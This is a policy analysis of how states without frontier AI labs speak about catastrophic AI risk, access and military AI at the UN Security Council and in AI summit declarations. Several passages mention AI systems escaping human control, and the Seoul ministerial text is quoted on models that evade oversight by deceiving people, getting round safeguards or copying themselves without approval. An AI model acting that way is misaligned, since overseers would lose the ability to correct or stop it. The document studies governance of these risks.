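# How states without frontier AI labs approach catastrophic AI risk at the United Nations

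## Which states are meant, and what can they do at the United Nations?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Since 2023, every leading model on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group, has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap is sometimes smaller. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a set of front-end coding tests, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

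Roughly 190 of the United Nations' 193 member states have no frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI models. Their governments cannot license a frontier lab, tax it or order it to halt a training run, but they would share the consequences if one of its models caused a catastrophe. Since July 2023, when the Security Council held its first debate on AI, many of these governments have used the UN to tell the two leading countries, the United States and China, and each other what they want done.

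### Middle powers

The most active governments in this group often describe their countries as middle powers, a term that diplomats and scholars use loosely. Most scholars define a middle power either by capability, as a state with less wealth, population and military strength than a great power and more than a small state, or by behaviour, as a state that habitually works through international institutions, looks for compromise and builds coalitions around particular problems. Higgott (2026), who helped develop the behavioural test with Andrew Cooper and Kim Nossal, now thinks that its picture of the "good international citizen" was always overstated and is out of date. Teo (2023), in *The Study of Middle Powers and Their Behaviour*, adds identity as a further approach and notes that the field still has no standard definition.

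Both tests have known faults. Capability rankings need a cut-off, and the data don't determine where it should fall. The behavioural test is circular: scholars identify middle powers by their foreign policy, find features that those states share, and then use the features to explain the foreign policy. Jordaan (2003), in *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations*, credits this objection to David Black. The test also gives states credit for good intentions. *Middle powers and the behavioural model*, an article on Brazil and South Africa, argues that a middle power must also be able to secure the outcomes it wants.

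So the lists differ, sometimes by a lot. Jordaan accepted Australia, Canada, Norway and Sweden as traditional middle powers, and countries such as Argentina, Malaysia and South Africa as emerging ones. He left out India, as a non-Western nuclear power, and most of the Middle East, because he thought a middle power supports the existing world order and wants other countries to become democracies. Higgott's 2026 survey drops that condition and includes the analyst Cliff Kupchan's "swing states", among them India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Kupchan also counts France and Germany, which Higgott mentions with some scepticism.

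Writers on AI have narrowed the term "middle power". Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* uses it for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, object that a definition based on wealth leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. They instead include countries that have no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives them some power over how companies deploy their models.

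For UN diplomacy, a middle power can be defined simply as a state below the great powers with enough weight to shape international rules, usually by working in coalitions. "States without frontier labs" is a wider group that also includes small states, whose votes in the General Assembly count just as much.

### The hard cases

Schwab and colleagues count a country as lacking a frontier lab if no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same threshold. It will become less useful as training runs grow, because a national project could cross it and still be well behind the leaders. It makes more sense to ask how far a country's best developer is behind the leaders, using the threshold as a rough guide.

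France and the United Kingdom are hard to classify. The French company Mistral trains and releases general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is below the threshold. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but an American owner, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts its research under Google. The index's hand-picked list of notable models for 2025 includes one each from France and the United Kingdom, 50 from the United States and 30 from China. Under the compute rule, both countries belong with the states without frontier labs, and Schwab and colleagues list them there. They fit that group less well at the UN, because each holds a permanent seat on the Security Council with a veto, and each has hosted an AI summit. It is more accurate to treat them as conveners, roughly the role that Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026)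 proposes for Britain.

South Korea, Japan, Canada, India and the United Arab Emirates all have national models but still count as states without frontier labs. South Korea comes closest to having one. It had five notable models in 2025, and its national project, which began in June 2025, aims for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading models. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the project was in trouble and the government was reviewing whether to go on with the final evaluation. A larger plan for 2027 followed days later. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) puts the state's share at 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 Nvidia chips and the rest training data. Even this plan aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, so the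 frontier remains out of reach for now.

The other four are further back. Canada's Cohere sells businesses models that they can run on their own machines and, like Mistral, falls below the compute line. The Emirates' Falcon models concentrate on Arabic and on smaller devices. India's government is funding domestic language models. Japan's Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra reaches the level of Anthropic's Mythos, but the system uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts, so it needs access to American models to work at that level.

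Money explains most of the gap between states with frontier AI labs and those without. Private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that no coalition of middle powers could match that sum dollar for dollar. Some of these countries now pool computing power. Canada, for example, is joining Europe's shared supercomputer network.

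### Three concerns, and why governments rank them differently

When these governments speak about AI at the UN, most of what they want concerns catastrophic risk, access or military AI. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. The extreme case of catastrophic risk is human extinction, which UN speakers tend to call "existential risk". Access is a country's ability to use, adapt and build AI, which takes computing power, data, skills, models and money. Military AI covers any use by armed forces, from logistics and targeting advice to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

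A government can take all three seriously and still put one first, and the order depends heavily on the criterion it uses. If it ranks by severity, catastrophic risk comes first even at a low probability, because people have to survive to benefit from computing power. If it ranks by how near and certain the harm is, military AI moves up, especially for a country with a war on its border. If it ranks by what it could change, access often comes first. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta has little say over a training run in California, but it can ask for data centres, training and credit, and sometimes get them.

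Two governments with identical beliefs about the danger could therefore give very different speeches. A government that gives a speech about access may still believe in the risk.

The case for putting access first got stronger in 2026. Anthropic had extended Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, its more limited public version (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Washington later lifted the restrictions, but allies had seen how quickly it could impose them. Poorer countries start from a much weaker position. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing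 country. It also found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none.

In an interview with Reed, Leicht said the worst outcome for countries without frontier models is that "they capture all the risk" and miss most of the benefits. A government that expects this has reason to care about both reducing the risk and gaining the benefits, but these goals can conflict. Strict rules on the most capable models might lower the risk but also serve as gatekeeping, in which a few states or companies use safety rules to keep everyone else out. Releasing powerful models widely would improve access but also give them to people who would misuse them.

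### What each UN body can do

The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind every member on matters of peace and security, since all members agree under the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. The United States, China or Russia could therefore each block a resolution to limit frontier training.

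Elected members have no veto, but they can influence the Council's agenda and block draft resolutions if enough of them act together. The presidency passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order, so an elected member holds it once or twice in its term. The president can propose a meeting on a theme it chooses, circulate a paper that frames the discussion and invite experts to brief. South Korea did this with AI in September 2025. The veto does not apply to setting the agenda, which is a procedural matter. States outside the Council can speak in an open debate but cannot vote. Seven elected members can block any draft by withholding their support, because that leaves at most eight votes and adoption requires nine.

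In the General Assembly, each member state has one vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions on AI can set up UN bodies, commission reports and establish wording that later texts copy, but they are recommendations and do not bind governments or companies.

How the Assembly adopts a resolution affects how much we can learn about states' positions. Often the president asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted without a vote. This shows only that no delegation disliked the text enough to force a vote, not that all 193 governments wanted it. Any delegation can request a recorded vote, and the UN then publishes who voted yes, voted no or abstained. Absences are hard to interpret because small missions miss votes for many reasons.

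A state can also sponsor a draft by putting its name to the text before adoption. Sponsorship is voluntary and public, so it is stronger evidence of support than going along with consensus. But it takes little effort, and governments sometimes sponsor a friend's draft as a favour. Explanations of vote are often the most useful documents. They are short statements in which a delegation explains why it voted as it did, or which paragraph it rejects in a text that it let through.

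AI summits, a series of meetings that Britain began in 2023, take place outside the UN. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and each government chooses whether to sign a non-binding declaration. Companies also attend and make their own pledges, but Natorski (2025) concludes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments keep the deciding role in AI diplomacy inside and outside the UN, and that they produce soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

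### What a speech can prove

A UN speech is good evidence of what a government was willing to say in public on a given day, but weak evidence of its real priorities, even when the speaker is honest. Speakers tend to address the forum's subject, so they talk about weapons in a Security Council debate on peace and security, and ask for access to AI when discussing a resolution on sustainable development. Speaking time is short, and many delegations speak for a bloc or rely on its agreed text. A government that doesn't mention extinction in a four-minute speech may not believe in the risk, may lack expertise in its ministry, or may think the subject will win no allies.

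Standard diplomatic wording can also mislead. Natorski shows that multilateral texts on AI routinely pair opportunity with risk. The declaration of the 2023 summit in Britain paired "enormous global opportunities" with the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and a 2024 General Assembly resolution did so in milder terms. A speaker who mentions both is probably just following the template. A government reveals more about its position when it departs from the template by asking for something specific, repeating the request in a forum where it is unwelcome, or voting against a partner.

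Budgets and laws offer an outside check on what governments say. South Korea's 4.7 trillion won is evidence about access that no speech could provide. Laws are harder to interpret. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas of AI governance they studied. But only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union imposed a binding duty on companies to evaluate the models they develop. That could mean that governments talk about severe risk more than they care about it. It could equally mean that they see little point in legislating for companies beyond their reach, and I know of no way to tell which from the laws alone. The study also excluded defence, so it can't be used to check what governments say about military AI.

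The meaning of "super intelligence" became less clear in September 2026. President Trump told the General Assembly that he planned to rename AI, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, and on 29 September he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead. Existing legal definitions did not change, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. AI developers typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. An American statement on "super intelligence" since the order may therefore concern a chatbot or a weather model. Delegates from other countries may still use the phrase in its older sense, and only the rest of the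 speech can show which meaning they intend.

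## What did states without frontier labs say in the Security Council in 2023?

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. All ten elected members were states without frontier labs: Albania, Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Britain held the presidency and had chosen the subject. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, anticipated no outcome in its forecast *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). With no text to negotiate, each delegation could speak for itself and did not have to defend a compromise or act on its words.

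*Letter dated 14 July 2023* (Woodward, 2023), the concept note that Britain's ambassador circulated before the meeting, mentioned experts' warnings that more general AI, not yet developed, could "endanger humanity", but none of its three guiding questions concerned extinction. At the meeting, the UN Secretary-General told members that AI's creators saw "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" ahead, and he backed calls for a new UN body to govern the technology (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). Two invited experts then spoke. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned about misuse and about systems that their makers do not understand, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction.

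So every delegation had heard about extinction twice before the first government spoke.

### The ten statements side by side

The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), a verbatim record, contains a statement from each of the fifteen members. The comparison below covers four points from the statements of the ten elected members. "None" means the speaker asked for nothing specific under that heading.

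| State | Risk named | Access asked for | Military demand | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | AI that people can no longer safely control; catastrophic outcomes; scams, misinformation, terrorist recruitment | Sharing of technological knowledge by advanced countries | None | A treaty if credible evidence of existential risk emerges; privacy and data laws; a global digital pact |
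| United Arab Emirates | Hatred and disinformation; attacks on critical infrastructure; bias | Equality in design and access; room for emerging countries to innovate | None | Common rules "before it is too late", without overregulation |
| Ghana | Autonomous weapons; an arms race; misuse by non-state groups | None | Restraint on autonomous weapons; voluntary notifications about military AI | Principles and frameworks agreed by the whole UN membership |
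| Gabon | Terrorists, criminals and hackers using AI | Training and local ownership of the technology that peace missions bring | None | A UN regulatory framework with control mechanisms; national rules |
| Brazil | AI combined with weapons of mass destruction; autonomous weapons; bias and error | None | Meaningful human control; norms on autonomous weapons; no link between AI and nuclear weapons | Long-term discussion in the General Assembly |
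| Ecuador | Robotised conflict; AI linked to nuclear weapons; terrorist misuse; mass surveillance | A narrower digital divide; partnerships for peaceful use | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons without sufficient human control | A legally binding international framework |
| Malta | Cyberattacks and disinformation; autonomous weapons; discriminatory decisions | None | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons; regulation of systems that respect humanitarian law | A global agreement on common standards |
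| Switzerland | Cyberoperations and disinformation; biased data | None | Prohibitions and restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons | A common framework based on existing law, with the Council monitoring threats |
| Albania | Disinformation; opaque models; new cyber and biological weapons | None | None | Updated rules, clear lines of responsibility, standards for state behaviour |
| Japan | Human failure to control AI; terrorist misuse; AI as a tool for rulers | None | Responsible and transparent military use; rules on lethal autonomous weapons | Human-centred, trustworthy AI under the rule of law, with many parties making the rules |

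### Mozambique: a treaty if the evidence comes

Mozambique was the only one of the ten to propose a remedy aimed at existential risk. Its deputy foreign minister, Gonçalves, also gave the bleakest account of AI of the ten. He said people feared that AI was advancing so fast that it "may no longer be safely controllable", and that their caution was warranted. Some models, he said, already had abilities that their creators could neither understand nor control. He warned of possible catastrophic outcomes and referred to the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He also described AI models as self-programming machines that continuously improve themselves, which overstated what the models of 2023 could do.

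The response he proposed was milder than his warning. He said that if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk, it would be crucial to negotiate an intergovernmental treaty to govern and monitor its use. He didn't say what would count as credible evidence, who would judge it or where governments would negotiate.

There are decent reasons for a condition like this. Treaties take diplomatic effort that a small foreign ministry can't easily spare, and Mozambique had little means of checking for itself whether Zeng was right. Its technology institute put the first version of a national AI strategy out for consultation only in May 2026, according to Hivos, a Dutch development organisation. But the condition suits some dangers much better than others. If terrorists came close to building a weapon with a model's help, that would warn governments, and they could then negotiate.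 If AI systems slipped out of human control, the first evidence to convince everyone might be the loss of control itself, and a treaty would come too late to help. Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on which findings would start negotiations, but Gonçalves did not propose that.

A government that wants no treaty may also favor waiting for evidence. Russia's representative, Polyanskiy, told the same meeting that the unknowns about AI still far outnumbered the knowns, that experts would probably need years to define the risks, and that Russia opposed any supranational oversight body. Mozambique also considered the evidence lacking, but said a treaty would be the proper response if that evidence emerged.

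Gonçalves of Mozambique attached no conditions to his request for technology. He wanted a global digital pact under which advanced countries would share technological knowledge with countries in the early stages of AI development. He presented this as a safety measure, saying that specialists, companies and governments could reduce misuse by working together. He ended by saying that data, computing power, electricity and skills are unevenly spread around the world, and that AI could become a source of conflict if it deepened those inequalities.

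Whether the treaty and the technology sharing would conflict depends on what "technological knowledge" covers. A treaty could leave training courses, data skills and practical know-how unrestricted. If the sharing extended to the most capable models, any serious monitoring regime would have to limit it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty handled a similar problem by letting states that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Gonçalves didn't mention this approach, and it would be hard to copy because, as Guterres noted that morning, AI tools can move around the world leaving very little trace, unlike nuclear material.

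Mozambique seems to have later dropped the existential-risk part of its position. According to the UN Security Council record of December 2024, its foreign minister, speaking on AI in the last weeks of the country's Council term, asked for binding rules on AI in armed conflict and for technology transfer, but did not mention existential risk. The 2023 passage may have reflected one speechwriter's reading in the first months after ChatGPT. The government may also have concluded that nobody would take up the idea, since nobody on the Council had.

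### The Emirates: early rules, light rules

Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant minister for advanced science and technology, told the Council that AI was outpacing Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months, and that governments were failing to keep up. He saw "a brief window of opportunity" in which the important players were willing to talk, and he wanted states to agree on rules "before it is too late". But he also said governments must not overregulate AI, because research in emerging countries matters for their growth and those countries need flexibility.

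Sharaf specified only that the rules should include mechanisms to stop AI tools from promoting hatred, misinformation and disinformation, and should require respect for international law. He didn't mention AI escaping human control. His two demands, as he stated them, don't contradict each other, because rules on harmful uses of AI are compatible with light rules on developing it.

They would conflict if the aim were to control dangerous development. A laboratory in an emerging country could in principle build a dangerous model. Sharaf gave no threshold, such as model size or computing power, for deciding which developers need flexibility and which need control. This mattered little in 2023, because almost all frontier development took place elsewhere. As computing power spreads, an exemption for emerging countries starts to look like a loophole.

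Five months later, on 19 December 2023, the UAE and Albania convened an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session outside the Council's official calendar, and opened it to all UN members. Sharaf's two priorities for an international framework were respecting national differences and stopping the "first-mover advantage" from perpetuating inequality. He also wanted strong mechanisms for transferring knowledge. These remarks suggest he wanted the rules early so that his government could negotiate before the leading countries had settled them among themselves.

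The UAE also had its own interests. It had appointed a minister of state for AI in 2017, as its UN mission told the Council on another occasion, and it was funding its own models. So when Sharaf spoke up for emerging countries, he also represented a rich investor that stood to gain from light regulation. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but Mozambique, a far poorer country, asked for the technology without asking for lighter rules.

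Gabon made the more modest and practical request that states, organisations and local populations learn how AI systems are made and distributed. Its ambassador said that drones, night vision and geolocation help peacekeepers protect civilians, but that these gains will probably disappear once the mission leaves unless local people have learned to use the technology and come to treat it as their own.

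### Weapons, and who should decide

Six of the ten made a demand about military AI, mostly about autonomous weapons, but their demands differed. Japan wanted to keep making rules within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Switzerland wanted prohibitions and restrictions, and Brazil wanted norms built on meaningful human control. Malta wanted to ban lethal autonomous weapons and regulate systems that fully respect humanitarian law.

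Ghana focused more on the rivalry behind autonomous weapons than on their legal status. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his mission's text of the speech, Agyeman (2023) called the integration of AI into autonomous weapons "a foremost source of concern". He argued from the history of atomic weapons that whenever one state seeks such an advantage, others work just as hard to cancel it. He therefore proposed that states voluntarily notify each other about their AI-enabled military systems and strategies, to avoid drifting into a war nobody intended. He also worried about drones in the hands of terrorist groups in Africa.

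Mozambique made no demand about AI weapons that day, even though it had an armed insurgency in its northern province of Cabo Delgado.

Ecuador went furthest, calling for a legally binding framework and a ban on autonomous weapons wherever humans can't keep sufficient control. It also used some of the strongest language of the meeting, which is easy to misread in the English record. There, Ecuador's ambassador, Pérez Loose, speaks of "an existential challenge that the Council cannot neglect" and then of the alignment problem, which he explains as ensuring that AI's discoveries "serve us rather than destroy us". But he spoke in Spanish, and in the Spanish record the "desafío existencial" is the robotisation of conflict. "Sus descubrimientos", translated as AI's discoveries, can just as well mean the researchers' own discoveries. His next sentence, on Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann asking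 themselves the same thing, supports that reading. Pérez Loose knew the vocabulary of AI safety and used it mainly to talk about weapons and the responsibility of scientists. Mozambique also used the word "existential", but the two governments had different dangers in mind.

Brazil came closest to describing catastrophic misuse. Its representative, França Danese, gave what he called "a very stern warning" about AI and weapons of mass destruction, citing reports that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. He also thought it premature to see AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, since its largest effects would probably come from civilian use. He wanted the long-term discussion to take place in the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Ghana agreed that the process should not be "the preserve of the Security Council".

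This disagreement over the forum ran through the meeting. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence"* (2023), published in December, contrasted the caution Brazil and Russia had shown with several members' view that the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI. Switzerland and Malta held that view, though Switzerland wanted the Council to take its legal guidance from the Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, but Brazil's preference for the Assembly is still rational for a country with only a temporary seat on the Council. Agyeman argued that the technology would be hard to restrain without a global consensus anyway.

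The other speakers did not endorse the warnings of extinction. Switzerland's ambassador, Baeriswyl, approvingly quoted Zeng's point that AI should never pretend to be human, but did not mention his remarks about human extinction. Albania's Hoxha attributed the warning about civilisation to "more alarmist" people, though he granted that AI's speed and opacity "rightly" raised serious questions. Japan's state minister, Takei, asked whether humanity had the self-discipline to control AI, then offered his political motto, "instead of worrying, deal with it".

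### How much the comparison can support

Mostly different states asked for access and for military limits. Mozambique, the UAE, Gabon and Ecuador asked for access, while Ghana, Brazil, Ecuador, Malta, Switzerland and Japan asked for military limits. Albania asked for neither. Wealth explains only part of this split. The three European states and Japan did not ask for access, but neither did Ghana or Brazil, and the wealthy UAE did.

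This division depends on how strictly one reads the statements. A stricter reader could leave only Mozambique and Ecuador in the access column, since Gabon mainly wanted local people to master the technology that peace missions bring, and the UAE partly wanted freedom from rules. A more generous reader could add Ghana, which wanted all UN members to have an equal say in guiding AI. The forum probably matters more than either reading, since Woodward had invited comments on peace and security and only one of her three questions mentioned sustainable development.

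Eight of the ten speakers, all but Brazil and Ecuador, raised concerns about misinformation or disinformation. The UN's press office gave the issue similar prominence in the heading of *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which quoted Guterres on hate speech and disinformation but left out his line about existential risk.

None of the ten took up Guterres's idea of a new UN body or Zeng's suggestion of a Council working group on AI. This is weak evidence that they opposed either idea, because delegations usually bring prepared texts. By December, Security Council Report was writing that some Council members supported a new body, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

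Of the fifteen members, China made the most direct demand about loss of control. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted countries to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur and that humankind can "press the pause button at critical moments". In the same speech he called for equal access for developing countries and criticized "exclusive small clubs" that block others' technological progress. The American representative spoke of misuse, bias and voluntary guidelines, and did not mention loss of control. China thus raised both of Mozambique's concerns, loss of control and access for developing countries, without Mozambique's condition about evidence.

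Ten speakers can't represent some 190 states. The Angolan newspaper O País explained in *Moçambique começou ontem mandato de dois anos no Conselho de Segurança* that the General Assembly fills the elected seats by region, with five for Africa and Asia, two for Latin America, two for Western Europe and other states, and one for Eastern Europe. In 2023 the elected members included three of Africa's 54 countries and none from South or Southeast Asia. India, South Korea and Canada were not members. Countries win these seats for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Natorski adds that states' involvement in the UN's work on AI varies with procedure and diplomatic capacity.

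It is also hard to know which technology the speakers had in mind. In *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, noted that nobody distinguished between narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, even though Zeng had mentioned superintelligence. When Malta proposed common standards for "AI", it could have meant recruitment software or a system more capable than any human.

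A government's silence on loss of control in 2023 also does not predict its later position. At the informal meeting that December, Denmark's ambassador, Lassen, spoke for eight Nordic and Baltic countries. The *Joint Nordic-Baltic statement at UNSC Arria-formula meeting on Artificial Intelligence* covered disinformation, the safety of peacekeepers, early warning and media literacy, but did not mention loss of control. The meeting's subject was hate speech and disinformation, which may explain the omission. In September 2026, two of the eight, Finland and Norway, launched an international appeal for control of frontier AI models.

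## What did the AI summits say about catastrophic risk, and who signed?

A government must accept all the wording of an AI summit declaration to sign it, so these texts show which statements about risk many governments could agree on. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024 and France the third in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). All four hosts count as states without frontier labs, so such states have set the agenda every time.

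The four meetings produced five main texts. The British government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Seoul, a small group of leaders issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and a larger group of ministers followed a day later with the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada posted the Paris statement, and India's embassy in Belgrade posted the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi with a list of endorsers. The table quotes each text on severe harm, loss of control and access.

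| Text | Signatories | Severe harm | Loss of control | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | policies that could "help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | None | "bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries" |
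| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | "the benefits of AI should be shared equitably" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union at the first count | None | None | "bridge digital divides" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency; two more countries within days | None; only "potential security aspects" | None | "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" |

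The words "extinction" and "existential" appear in none of the five. Nor does military AI, which has its own series of summits.

### From "catastrophic" to "security aspects"

At Bletchley, governments said the danger came from the most capable general-purpose models, whose abilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They expected harm from deliberate misuse or problems of control, and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that developers of such models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The declaration says much less about access. One sentence near the middle welcomes policies that help developing countries, but nobody promised to fund any.

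Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 had no frontier labs. They included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, so the warning about catastrophic harm had support outside the West from the start. The United States and China also signed. New Zealand joined almost a year later, in October 2024. Finland and Norway, which launched their own appeal on frontier AI in 2026, are not signatories.

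The ministers in Seoul dropped the word "catastrophic" in favour of "severe risks", but their text is more precise. They named two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One was giving non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission". Testers can look for those abilities in a model, whereas the phrase "catastrophic harm" gives them little idea where to start.

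The ministers also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this under a headline about "red lines". Most of the signatories had no frontier models to apply the thresholds to. The passage on outside evaluation covers models "developed in our jurisdictions", which in practice meant mainly the United States and, through Google DeepMind, Britain. China, the other country with leading developers, did not sign. Neither did Brazil or Ireland, though all three had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand signed in Seoul but had not signed at Bletchley.

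The Paris statement dropped the wording on severe risk and did not include the promised thresholds. Its signatories commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety, but the only risk they named themselves was to the integrity of information. They wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe", focused on science, policy standards and practical solutions, and preferred open models. They also stressed narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own capacity.

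ThePrint, an Indian news site, counted 58 countries plus the European and African Unions as signatories. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) later put the figure at 61, apparently counting the African Union. Canada, China, Germany and India signed. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

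A year later, the governments that met in New Delhi adopted a text that does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". One phrase from Bletchley seems to have survived in a milder form, though the similarity may be accidental. In 2023, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent", while the 2026 text says that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". As remedies, the governments in New Delhi proposed technical solutions, policy frameworks that leave room for innovation, and "industry-led voluntary measures".

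Access moved to the front of the declaration, where the first topic after the preamble is "Democratizing AI Resources". Signatories recognise the importance of "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI", but the provisions on access are also weak. Signatories "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is "voluntary and non-binding", and of several platforms and playbooks with a similar status. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about three pages. No government promised computing power, money or a deadline. The declaration is mostly about the priority of the states that had come for access, but it gave them little they could use.

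The New Delhi declaration's list of endorsers is three times as long as Bletchley's. It includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, as well as twelve African countries, compared with three at Bletchley. Mozambique told the Security Council in 2023 that evidence of existential risk should lead to a treaty, but it endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not mention existential risk. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 endorsements by 24 February, after Costa Rica and Guatemala joined.

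Nigeria and Türkiye signed at Bletchley and in Seoul but are not on the New Delhi list. South Africa, Ghana, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam and Argentina are also missing from it. Their absence does not prove that they objected. The list stayed open after the summit, so some governments may have been slow to sign, and nothing in the text seems likely to have offended them.

### The host's agenda or the longer guest list?

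This shift may have happened because each host wrote its own priorities into the text, or because more participants had to agree on it, which limited it to what all of them could accept.

The hosts clearly influenced what the summits covered. Britain convened the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and the declaration is mostly about that. South Korea widened the subject. The Korea Economic Institute notes that before the Seoul summit President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, published a joint article on "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", and those three themes became the three parts of the ministerial statement. Yoon described the common ground as a balance between risks and opportunities, Asia Business Daily reported.

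The Korean influence also shows in small details. The ministers encouraged companies to save energy by "applying low-power AI chips", a surprisingly specific product for a diplomatic text. South Korea has a large chip industry, and Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* led with the chips in its headline, ahead of anything about weapons or human oversight.

India added more, organising the declaration around seven "Chakras", or pillars, and three "Sutras", which The Week lists as people, planet and progress. The text opens with a Sanskrit motto about the welfare of all. India's additions include the charter on diffusion, a "Global AI Impact Commons" for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another, a network of scientific institutions and principles for retraining workers. According to The Week, earlier summits had significantly emphasised frontier risks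 and India "widened the lens" to development. That is true of Bletchley and Seoul but not of Paris, a summit India co-chaired, where the declaration had already left out severe risks.

The host's agenda explains less well why the language on catastrophic risk was dropped. South Korea added two themes, and its summit still produced the most detailed passage on loss of control in any of the five texts, though having Britain as co-chair surely helped. India had signed that passage and the earlier Bletchley warning, so its government had no standing objection to the wording, and a summit focused on development could have kept a paragraph on these risks.

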